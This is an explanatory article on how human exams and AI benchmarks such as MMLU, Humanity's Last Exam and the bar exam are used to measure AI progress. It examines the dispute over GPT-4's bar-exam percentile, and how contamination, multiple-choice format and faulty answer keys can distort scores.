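# Measuring AI progress with human exams: what the scores show, where they mislead, and what could replace them

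## What are exam benchmarks, and why were they used to track AI?

An exam benchmark is a human exam, or a set of questions in exam form, that researchers use to score an AI system. They give the system the questions, compare its answers with a key, and report the percentage it got right, usually next to the score of some group of people. Developers publish these percentages in launch announcements, and journalists have used them to gauge how far the technology has come. A pass on the bar exam, or a gain of thirty points in a year, looks like progress. The kind of progress depends on what the exam measures when a machine takes it, and people who cite the scores have had quite different ideas of what that is.

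Some of the tests are real exams that institutions set for people, such as the SAT for American college applicants, the bar exam for lawyers and the licensing exams for doctors. Others are school tests, such as New York State's Regents science test for fourth-graders, who are about nine. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Davis, 2014) quotes a 2011 question in which pupils had to say why a bicycle goes faster on a smooth road than on a rough one. The options were less gravity, more gravity, less friction and more friction, and the correct answer was "less friction".

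AI researchers have also assembled question sets that look like human exams but are meant for scoring machines. The best known is MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One of its medical questions describes a 33-year-old man who bleeds during thyroid removal and afterwards has low blood calcium. The model has to pick which of four blood vessels, if damaged, would explain the low calcium.

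Psychological tests differ from both. Psychologists design intelligence tests and personality questionnaires to estimate a trait rather than mastery of a syllabus, and they interpret a person's result by comparing it with other people's, often those of the same age. Researchers have also given these tests to machines. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, recounts that in 2013 a group gave ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, an adapted IQ test for preschool children. The group reported that ConceptNet had the verbal IQ of a four-year-old.

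### From the SAT to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers began using human exams as goals for AI before today's language models existed. Among the early efforts Davis lists, Barker and colleagues described in 2004 a system that scored a 3, a pass, on two sections of the Advanced Placement chemistry exam for American high-school students. Brachman and colleagues suggested in 2005 that researchers build a program to pass the SAT. In 2013 Clark, Harrison and Balasubramanian chose the fourth-grade Regents science test as their target, and Strickland wrote about an AI that could pass the entrance exams of the University of Tokyo. Davis thought these long-term research goals were badly chosen, but he expected that reaching them would take major advances in knowledge representation, reasoning and the interpretation of diagrams.

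Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, changed what the exams were for. Researchers no longer had to build a chemistry program for a chemistry exam. One model could attempt every subject, so they could track its average score across subjects. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU for this purpose on 7 September 2020, and made it harder than the tests then in use, on which models had begun to outscore people. Most language models of the day scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. The best, OpenAI's GPT-3, reached 43.9%. Hendrycks's team estimated that human experts, each answering in their own field, would get about 89.8%.

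Real exams regained attention in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 included a table of the model's results on tests that people take, such as the SAT, Advanced Placement exams and the bar exam. OpenAI also gave percentiles, the share of human test-takers the model would have beaten. The bar exam percentile, around the 90th, became the most famous figure in the table and later the most disputed.

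In January 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit that Hendrycks directs, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced it, explains that a new test was needed because models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, which limited what anyone could learn about the strongest systems. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers tested each submission on leading models and rejected the ones that the models got right. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports more than 70,000 attempted submissions, of which about 13,000 stumped the models; expert review cut these to 2,500. One of the remaining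 questions is how many paired tendons a small oval bone in hummingbirds supports.

### The case for using exams

Davis listed the advantages of standardised tests before arguing against them. Large numbers of questions already exist, which saves months of writing. Outsiders wrote them, so AI researchers cannot tailor the problems to the strengths of their own programs. Professionals have checked the questions and the answer key, and many people have taken the tests, which provides a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The public also accepts the results without needing the method explained, because most people know roughly what it takes to pass a school exam, while few can interpret a score on a test that a laboratory devised for itself.

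Davis accepted only the last of these as a serious advantage, and he thought it was also a disadvantage. A reader who learns that a program passed a physics exam will assume that it understands physics as a high-school senior does. Davis rejected that assumption because exams leave out whatever is too obvious to ask a person.

Only part of this case applies to question sets written for machines. HLE's organisers had to recruit many contributors and pay for the best questions, whereas human exams already exist. AI researchers ran the selection. No population of students has sat HLE, and few newspaper readers can judge how hard the hummingbird question is. Such a set is still cheap to mark. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* points out that precise questions with closed-ended answers allow automatic grading, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to test dozens of models a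 year on thousands of questions.

Attitudes to secrecy also reversed. In 2014 Davis urged researchers never to use an exam that its owners release only under a non-disclosure agreement, because nobody could then discuss how a program handled particular questions. But language models train on text from the open web, which may include published exams and their answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published most of HLE but kept some questions private, to check periodically whether models do better on the public questions than they should.

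### How quickly the scores rose

*Saturation* is the point at which the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. MMLU reached it a little over four years after GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. By mid-2024, leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all scored about 88%, and by January 2025 the best had passed 90%, which is above the estimate for human experts. Some answers in MMLU's key are wrong, so the real ceiling is below 100% and small differences among scores in the nineties mean little. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, gave ten answer options instead of four, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on it.

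HLE scores started much lower, with a top score of 8.3% at launch, from OpenAI's o1. The organisers thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025, which was slightly too early. In January 2026 the best result in an article from the University of Sydney (2026) was 38.3%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and Live Science reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by 12 February. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, which collects the evaluation company's own runs of the test, listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 61.4%. The highest figure of late 2026 is a developer's own result, the 74.2% that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists for that model.

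These numbers are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is for a model with tools, which can include web search or the ability to run code. Two models appear in both Anthropic's table and the one from Artificial Analysis, and Anthropic's scores for them are more than six points higher (67.7% against 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 65.6% against 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1). Tools probably account for much of that gap, though the two companies also ran the test separately. The first scores were very low partly because the organisers had thrown out every question that the models of 2024 answered correctly. A model will have missed some of the remaining questions by bad luck, and a successor no more able than the original would get a few of them right.

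Even so, the rise is too large for such effects to explain away. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, puts the gain on HLE at 30 percentage points in a single year and notes that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. HLE itself has not saturated if the word means near-perfect scores, as Epoch AI describes it, because 74% falls short of that. But evaluators have begun to move on from it. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* labelled both HLE and MMLU-Pro "Legacy", and the company's main index included HLE-Diamond instead, a revised set of 1,000 questions that the exam's makers had released on 22 September. Within two months of that release, the best score on the revised set was 80.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 72.2%, Gemini 4 Neon with 71.3% and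 Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with 44.9%. The revised set still separates models, but it leaves less room for improvement than HLE did when it was first released.

### Three claims that a score may support

Test designers distinguish between a score and what it is meant to measure. A *construct* is an ability or trait that they want to measure but cannot observe directly. Legal reasoning is a construct, and the number of correct answers on a bar exam is evidence of it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. *Predictive validity*, which is narrower and easier to check, is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. A college can check it by comparing students' SAT scores with their later grades. How much of each kind of validity a test needs depends on the claim its scores are used to support.

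The most modest claim is that one model beats another. This requires that both models take the same test under the same conditions, that the test is not saturated, and that the gap is larger than chance would produce. To account for chance, Scale AI ranks one model above another on HLE only if the lower end of the better model's 95% confidence interval is above the upper end of the other's. For a model that answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, that interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 2,500 questions and a score near 60%, the interval is about two points either side. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in the Artificial Analysis runs, 61.4% against 59.1%, is therefore a tie under Scale AI's rule. The rule is cautious, because both models answer the same questions and a question-by-question comparison could detect a smaller difference. Claude Fable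 5.2's eight-point lead on HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, is large enough to satisfy the rule.

Whether a model equals a person depends on which people the human baseline describes. For GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Artificial Analysis gives two baselines, 65% for experts with doctorates and 34% for skilled non-experts who could use the web. A model that scores 50% does better than the non-experts and worse than the experts. On broader exams, the baseline of 89.8% for MMLU and the figure of about 90% that Live Science gives for HLE describe specialists answering in their own fields. No one person would score 90% across MMLU's 57 subjects, let alone the hundred or so in HLE, so a model at that level has matched a panel of experts rather than any individual. The comparison also requires construct validity, meaning that the same score has to reflect the same ability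 in the model and the person. ConceptNet's score failed this requirement. When a *Computerworld* headline declared the AI system as smart as a four-year-old, Davis replied that four-year-olds make up stories, chat and learn language at great speed, none of which ConceptNet could do.

The strongest claim someone can draw from an exam score is that the model can do the job. That claim needs predictive validity, meaning evidence that exam scores predict performance at work. Scale AI, which helped create HLE, does not claim this. It wrote that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Anthropic's table allows a rough comparison between HLE and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.6% on HLE and 17.9% on the index. Its successor, Claude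 Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% and 41.3%, so its score on the freelance projects more than doubled while its exam score rose by less than nine points. GPT-6 Astra was eight points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the exam but three points ahead of it on the projects. Anthropic compiled these figures, which are partly about its own models, and only four models have results on both tests, far too few to estimate how well one score predicts the other.

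## Did GPT-4 really score in the top tenth on the bar exam?

GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam. The claim that it scored in the top tenth is much weaker, because the only comparison group that comes close to supporting it probably consisted mostly of people who had already failed the exam. The claim comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which reported a score of 298 out of 400. Its abstract described the result as "around the top 10% of test takers". The figure spread quickly among lawyers. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) repeated it a month later, announcing what the testers called a watershed moment.

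### What the exam contains and how GPT-4 took it

The National Conference of Bar Examiners writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. It lasts 12 hours over two days and has three parts:

- The Multistate Bar Exam has 200 multiple-choice questions, takes six hours and is worth 200 of the 400 points.
- The Multistate Essay Exam has six questions of half an hour each and is worth 120 points. Candidates read a page or so of facts, work out which legal issues they raise and write an answer from memory.
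- The Multistate Performance Test has two 90-minute tasks and is worth 80 points. Candidates get a file of documents and a small library of law, and have to produce something a junior lawyer might write, such as a memo. The library contains all the law they need, and it may contradict the law they know.

Each state sets its own pass mark, between 260 and 273 points, and 270 is the most common. Most states set no minimum for any one part, so a candidate can make up for weak essays with strong multiple-choice answers.

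OpenAI left the exam to outside collaborators, two law and technology researchers and two employees of Casetext, a legal technology company. They report the results in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024). For the multiple-choice part, they bought an official full-length practice exam and gave GPT-4 one question at a time, asking it to rank its top three answers. They varied the prompt and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and ran the whole exam three times for each combination. GPT-4 averaged 75.7% correct, against 68% for human test-takers, and scored above the human average in five of seven subjects. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), which was also the worst subject for people.

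For the written parts, Katz and colleagues used the real questions from the July 2022 exam. They split each question into its sub-questions, lightly reworded them and gave them to GPT-4 separately, because it wrote fuller answers that way. Two of them, a law professor and a practising attorney, then read the answers and agreed on grades. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tasks, where a 4 generally counts as a pass. It made mistakes, for example in dividing the assets of an invalid trust and in applying the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old rule of property law.

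These grades came to 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tasks. Adding 157 points for multiple choice gives the published paper's total of 297. OpenAI's total of 298 reflects a multiple-choice score of 158, a difference too small to matter.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

The National Conference of Bar Examiners does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. States mostly report pass rates, since a licence requires only a pass. OpenAI must therefore have got its percentile from another source, which Eric Martínez (2024) tried to identify in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. He found nothing about the Uniform Bar Exam in the sources OpenAI listed for its other exam percentiles.

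OpenAI probably took its percentiles from a footnote in an early draft of the paper by Katz's team and rounded them. The footnote cited an unnamed "percentile chart from a recent exam administration" and put ChatGPT below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 "approaching the 90th". OpenAI's table lists "~10th" for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, and "~90th" for GPT-4. Strictly speaking, a score approaching the 90th percentile is not in the top 10%.

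The most prominent charts online were from Illinois, which published percentiles for its own, similar bar exam until it switched to the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile and 290 at the 85th, so GPT-4's 298 was just short of the 90th. On the latest July chart, 300 was at the 70th percentile and 290 at the 59th, which puts 298 at about the 68th, more than twenty percentile points lower than on the February chart.

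The charts differ because different people take the exam in February and July. Most February candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeat takers. Repeat takers do worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

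The same score can rank very differently in different groups, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a group's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The rank of a score *x* then depends only on *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, the number of standard deviations it is above the mean. If the mean is 265 and the standard deviation is 25, a score of 298 gives *z* = 33/25 = 1.32, which is higher than about 91% of the group. In a group with a mean of 290 and a standard deviation of 26, the same score gives *z* = 8/26 ≈ 0.31, which is higher than only about 62%.

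### Martínez's estimates

July is a fairer comparison than February, but even in July about 23% of candidates nationally are repeat takers, who score 16 points lower than first-timers on the multiple-choice part. Martínez therefore wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-timers alone, but no chart exists for them, so he estimated their scores. The examiners had published a mean multiple-choice score of 143.8 for first-timers. They also scale the written part to have about the same mean and spread as the multiple-choice part, so he doubled 143.8 to get a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He estimated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and its pass rate among first-timers. If 30% of a group fail, for instance, the pass mark is about 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, so dividing the distance in points between them by 0.52 gives the standard deviation. His results imply a standard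 deviation of about 35 points, which puts GPT-4's score 0.3 standard deviations above the first-timers' mean.

He then excluded everyone who scored below 270 to compare GPT-4 only with people who had passed. The table gives GPT-4's percentile in each group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written parts (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
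| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, and people often quote that figure. But it corresponds to a score of 300, and GPT-4 scored 298, which the paper's results put at the 45th percentile. Martínez estimates that 62% of first-time takers score below 298 and 31% score below the passing mark of 270. Of the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats (62 − 31)/69, or 45%.

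Some retellings also conflict with the table. An article on JD Supra, a legal news site, put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile on both the multiple-choice and written portions. On the written portion, GPT-4 scored below that level even against the February candidates, and it was slightly below the median against the July candidates.

The bottom row is the least certain. To rank GPT-4's written score among successful candidates, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. He concedes that this is implausible, though he expects errors on the two halves to balance out. Some people with weak essays pass because of their multiple-choice answers, and GPT-4 would outrank many of them, so the 15th percentile is probably somewhat too low. The row also leaves out lawyers who passed on a second or third attempt, whose scores were probably lower.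 The 62nd percentile is more certain. It depends on the bell-curve assumption and on New York being typical, but an earlier version that used Illinois data for the standard deviation gave similar results.

GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 still looks large. OpenAI had reported a jump from about the 10th percentile to about the 90th. Martínez estimates a jump from the 2nd to the 62nd among first-time test takers, and he calls it impressive, partly because he finds that GPT-3.5 did worse than OpenAI thought.

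### Was the score itself right?

The percentiles so far are based on GPT-4's score of 298, without checking the score itself. Martínez checked the multiple-choice half by buying the same practice exam and repeating the test 50 times, with two more temperature settings than the original. GPT-4 got 75.6% right, about the same as before, and changing the temperature made no significant difference.

The prompt mattered more. The model scored 70.9% when he asked it only to "answer the following question", and 79.5% when he gave it detailed instructions and several worked examples. Those scores convert to roughly 150 and 164 scaled points, or the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time test-takers. So even with the comparison group fixed, GPT-4's percentile on this half of the exam varies with the prompt, and the published score is somewhere in the middle of a wide range.

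*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, a 2025 paper about training language models for the multiple-choice part of the exam, repeats Martínez's figures and adds the objection that the original study presented only GPT-4's best performances. This is wrong for the multiple-choice part, where Katz and colleagues reported the average of all their runs. The paper also rightly objects that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's check of its own training data for the exam questions.

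GPT-4's score on the written half is harder to defend. Real graders are trained to apply a detailed guide to each question. Before they start, they all mark the same 30 anonymous essays and compare grades until they agree on what earns a 4 or a 5. Martínez points out that Katz's team used no such guide and reported no training in bar exam grading. The team compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from Maryland, written by people who had passed, but nobody knows what grades those answers received. The team's two graders also knew they were marking a machine's answers.

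The conversion of grades into points is another problem. GPT-4's written answers were graded 4.2 out of 6, which is 70%, and it got 70% of the 200 points for the written parts, or 140. Bar examiners do not convert grades this way. They scale written grades to the multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 earns fewer points in a sitting where the other candidates wrote well. GPT-4's essays were never part of a sitting, so 140 may be wrong even if every grade was right.

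OpenAI's own table gives another reason for doubt, because GPT-4 did poorly on other exams that involve writing. It scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on Advanced Placement English Literature, and around the 54th on the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination, which American graduate schools use for admissions. It did no better than GPT-3.5 on either. It would be odd for its writing to have improved so much on the bar exam alone, although legal essays also reward knowledge of the law.

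Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official grading, but they say that they argued over each grade and tried to be conservative, and that other lawyers graded samples of the answers at least as highly. They also published all the answers so that readers could judge for themselves. Martínez thanks Katz, among others, for comments on a working version of his critique, and the final version of Katz's paper lists the critique in its references. That version still concludes that GPT-4 passed "by a significant margin", and compares the model's total score with the states' pass marks.

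The two sides agree on that narrower conclusion. GPT-4 had 28 points to spare in a state with a pass mark of 270. It would have failed there only if its written score had been below 112 instead of 140, which means an average grade below 3.4 on the conversion that Katz's team used. An error of that size is unlikely, but a smaller one would still change the percentile a good deal. If the written score were nine points too high, a case Martínez considers, GPT-4's rank on the written half would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-timers, and its total would fall to 289, close to their average.

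### From a percentile to a licence

GPT-4 dates from March 2023, and we can't use its percentiles to predict how later models would score. But any newer model's bar exam percentile would have the same problem, because someone still has to choose the people it is ranked against.

In *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Alexander (2024) reports that Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers for a claim about test-takers, and with people who passed for a claim about lawyers. Even then, Martínez sees a problem with the human scores, because candidates gain almost nothing from points above the pass mark and so have little reason to aim for them. He compares them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes to join the army. Many could train to run it faster, but they have better uses for their time. A high percentile on the bar exam is therefore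 weaker evidence of a test-taker's relative ability than a high percentile on the LSAT, the law school admission test, where every point can help.

Even a correct percentile would not show that GPT-4 could practise law. The exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and Martínez notes that lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. States do not treat the exam as sufficient for human candidates, who have typically spent seven years at university, three of them in law school. Many states also require a separate exam in professional ethics. For GPT-4, the bar exam score was nearly the only evidence. Katz and colleagues, who were enthusiastic about using the model in legal services, warned that it might invent sources, misread facts or ignore ethical rules, and recommended that a human check its work.

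## How much of a score comes from memory, question format or faulty questions?

For the strongest recent models, memorized questions probably add only a few points to an exam score. Small models gain more from memory, and so may models whose developers prepared them for a particular kind of test. The multiple-choice format can add far more points than memory does for the strongest models, while errors in the answer key mostly lower scores. Memory, format and faulty questions can affect any exam benchmark, although GPT-4's bar exam result was disputed mainly over its grading and comparison group.

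### Memory of the questions

If an exam question and its answer were in a language model's training data, the model may repeat the answer without working it out. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's scores on questions published before its training data ends with its scores on similar questions published later. The software engineer Horace He did this for GPT-4 in 2023, using easy problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. GPT-4 solved all 10 problems from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. If the two groups were equally hard and publication date made no difference, the chance that all 10 solved problems would be older ones would be 1 in 184,756.

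*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, from AI Snake Oil, a newsletter critical of exaggerated claims about AI, reported that GPT-4 regularly solved easy contest problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that month. Given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, although it had no internet access.

OpenAI's published Codeforces result was not inflated, because the company tested GPT-4 on recent problems, and it did very badly on them. For the other exams, AI Snake Oil knew of no clean way to sort the questions by date, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's own check. OpenAI removed the spaces and symbols from each question, picked three 50-character strings at random and searched the training data for them. If any string appeared there, OpenAI discarded the question and recalculated the score.

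A little rewording defeats this check. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, give an example from GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" becomes "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the problem is reworded similarly. The arithmetic is identical, but the longest string the two versions share is "muffins for her friends", which is 20 letters long without spaces and punctuation.

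Yang's team then trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, on reworded MMLU questions. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about GPT-4's level, and string matching didn't detect the reworded questions. The model trained on the reworded test 16 times, so the result shows what a developer could hide but isn't an estimate of what happens by accident.

Accidental copies are common too. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that would teach a model to solve a test question, however they were worded. They found at least one such item for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. OpenAI's 50-character method would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces copies and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.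 The study's definition of a copy is broad, though. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, a routine programming task, and learning to do that from ordinary code isn't obviously cheating.

The same team measured how much such copies affect scores. They trained models further on a mixture in which reworded questions from MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, made up 4 items in 10,000, their estimate of the natural rate. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions with no copies in the mixture. However, the team had found no copies of MuSR in the part of Olmo 3's data that they searched, so the experiment shows what contamination at that rate could do, not that Olmo 3's own MuSR score was too high.

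### GSM1k and its successors

If a model has memorised a test, it should do worse on a new test of the same difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) paid people to write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and aimed for a given number of solution steps. The team then discarded problems until the answers matched GSM8K's in size.

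The new GSM1k problems were compared with those in GSM8K in several ways to see whether they matched. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Others solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two old models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Almost all sizes and versions of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models that were better at predicting GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, as expected if they had memorised some of it, but the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

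Zhang and colleagues think strong models had probably learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test. They consider this more likely than leading developers having filtered their data better, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

Later checks found a similar split between small and large models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested four open models of two to four billion parameters for memorised text. The test flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K samples across the models, but none in a version of GSM8K with redefined operations. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced the names and categories in a logic test. Falcon3 10B's score fell significantly, while Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did no worse.

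The strongest models still show signs of having seen public tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 correctly guessed hidden parts of existing benchmark questions far more often than hidden parts of new ones. On a tax-law test in *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had a contamination score of about 90% and answered 94.9% of questions correctly, compared with about 30% and 85.7% for the older GPT-4.1. But a more capable model should be better at both guessing missing text and tax law, so these figures cannot show how much memory contributed.

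*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), a study of medical exams, allows a rough estimate of how much memory adds to a score. It showed models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. The best two, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, reconstructed about 26% of the questions. The twelve models in this comparison were on average 7.4 points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. If memory explained that whole gap, it would add about 0.26 × 7.4, or two points, to a top model's total score. The true figure could be lower, because easy questions are probably also easier to reconstruct, or higher, if models remember answers to questions they cannot reconstruct.

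### Practice for a type of test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on many questions of the same type as those in the test, without using any from the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They do not consider it cheating, and human candidates do much the same with practice papers. It becomes a problem when someone compares a model trained this way with one that was not.

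They took 56 models of up to 70 billion parameters and fitted their scores on MMLU and GSM8K to the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so *θ* is the advantage of newer models at equal computing power. That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

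The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and an older family called Pythia, but after equal practice none of the three was ahead.

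Results on two further tests, ARC and HellaSwag, show that memorised questions do not explain this well. The usual scoring method checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no advantage under that method. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with four lettered options, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. They had improved at answering multiple-choice questions, with no evident gain in knowledge.

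This weakens the common inference that if a newer model outscores an older one of the same size, methods of building models have improved. After the adjustment, progress since November 2023 was about a sixth of what it had seemed. However, the analysis holds computing power constant, so it does not apply to gains from larger training runs. It also does not cover the largest models or the later reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

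### Where the right answer is, and whether it is there at all

An option's position can affect whether a model chooses it. *Maya a1* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which reordering the options changed accuracy by several points. In *SCOPE* (2025), ChatGPT and Llama models tended to choose the first of four options, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last.

A preference for option A helps when A is correct and hurts when it isn't, so much of the effect cancels out if the correct answers are spread evenly. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by moving the correct answer through all four positions on a test of teaching knowledge. Some models avoided D, but the average over the four positions was very close to the ordinary score. Position bias could therefore explain a lead of a point or two, but is unlikely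 to explain a high score.

Position bias has also shrunk. According to *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt significantly reduced the bias in almost every model, although the performance of a very small one, Qwen3-1.7B, varied a good deal with the position of the correct answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) shuffled the answer options on the American law school admission test for eight reasoning models and found no meaningful effect.

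Removing the correct answer is a harder test. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the American medical licensing exam, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. On those 68, all six models scored lower than on the originals. The two reasoning models dropped the least, with DeepSeek-R1 losing 8.8 points and OpenAI's o3-mini 16.2. Llama 3.3 70B dropped the most, from 80.9% to 42.7%.

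Bedi's team concluded that the models were matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning through the cases. But the change also makes the questions harder for anyone who answers by elimination, which could explain the lower scores too. A test-taker who picks the most plausible option will usually be right on the original and wrong on the new version, where the most plausible treatment listed is a bad one. People may do this too, but no doctors or students took the altered test, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost.

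Nananukul and Kejriwal went further in September 2026 and removed the answer options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each free-text answer matched the key. A human expert checked 50 of its verdicts across this task and the reconstructions, and agreed with 49. Average accuracy over twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Google's two MedGemma models, which are specialised for medicine, lost the most, at 40.0 and 37.6 points.

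Lucky guesses account for only a small part of the 31-point drop. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 82.3% means *k* is 76.4%, so guessing adds about six points. Most of the remainder probably comes from the model recognising an answer it could not produce, or ruling out the others. Some of the remainder may be unfair to the models, since an open question can have several sensible answers until the options narrow them down.

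Multiple choice also made the models look more alike. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and by 13.4 without them. The presence of options therefore still matters for the best models, although their order hardly does any more. Doctors diagnosing a patient are not given a short list that includes the correct answer.

### Wrong answer keys

Exam questions can have no correct option, two correct options, or a wrong answer key. Sound questions are hard to write even in school arithmetic. Zhang's team had a second person solve each of the 2,108 problems first written for GSM1k and discarded those on which the two answers differed. Only 1,419 problems passed. Some of the disagreements will have been the second person's mistakes.

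MMLU had no comparable clean-up before it became the standard test. Gema and colleagues (2024) had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, for *Are We Done with MMLU?* and estimated that 6.5% contain an error. In virology the figure was 57%. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) cite that audit in *Position* as one reason not to treat benchmark scores as measurements of intelligence.

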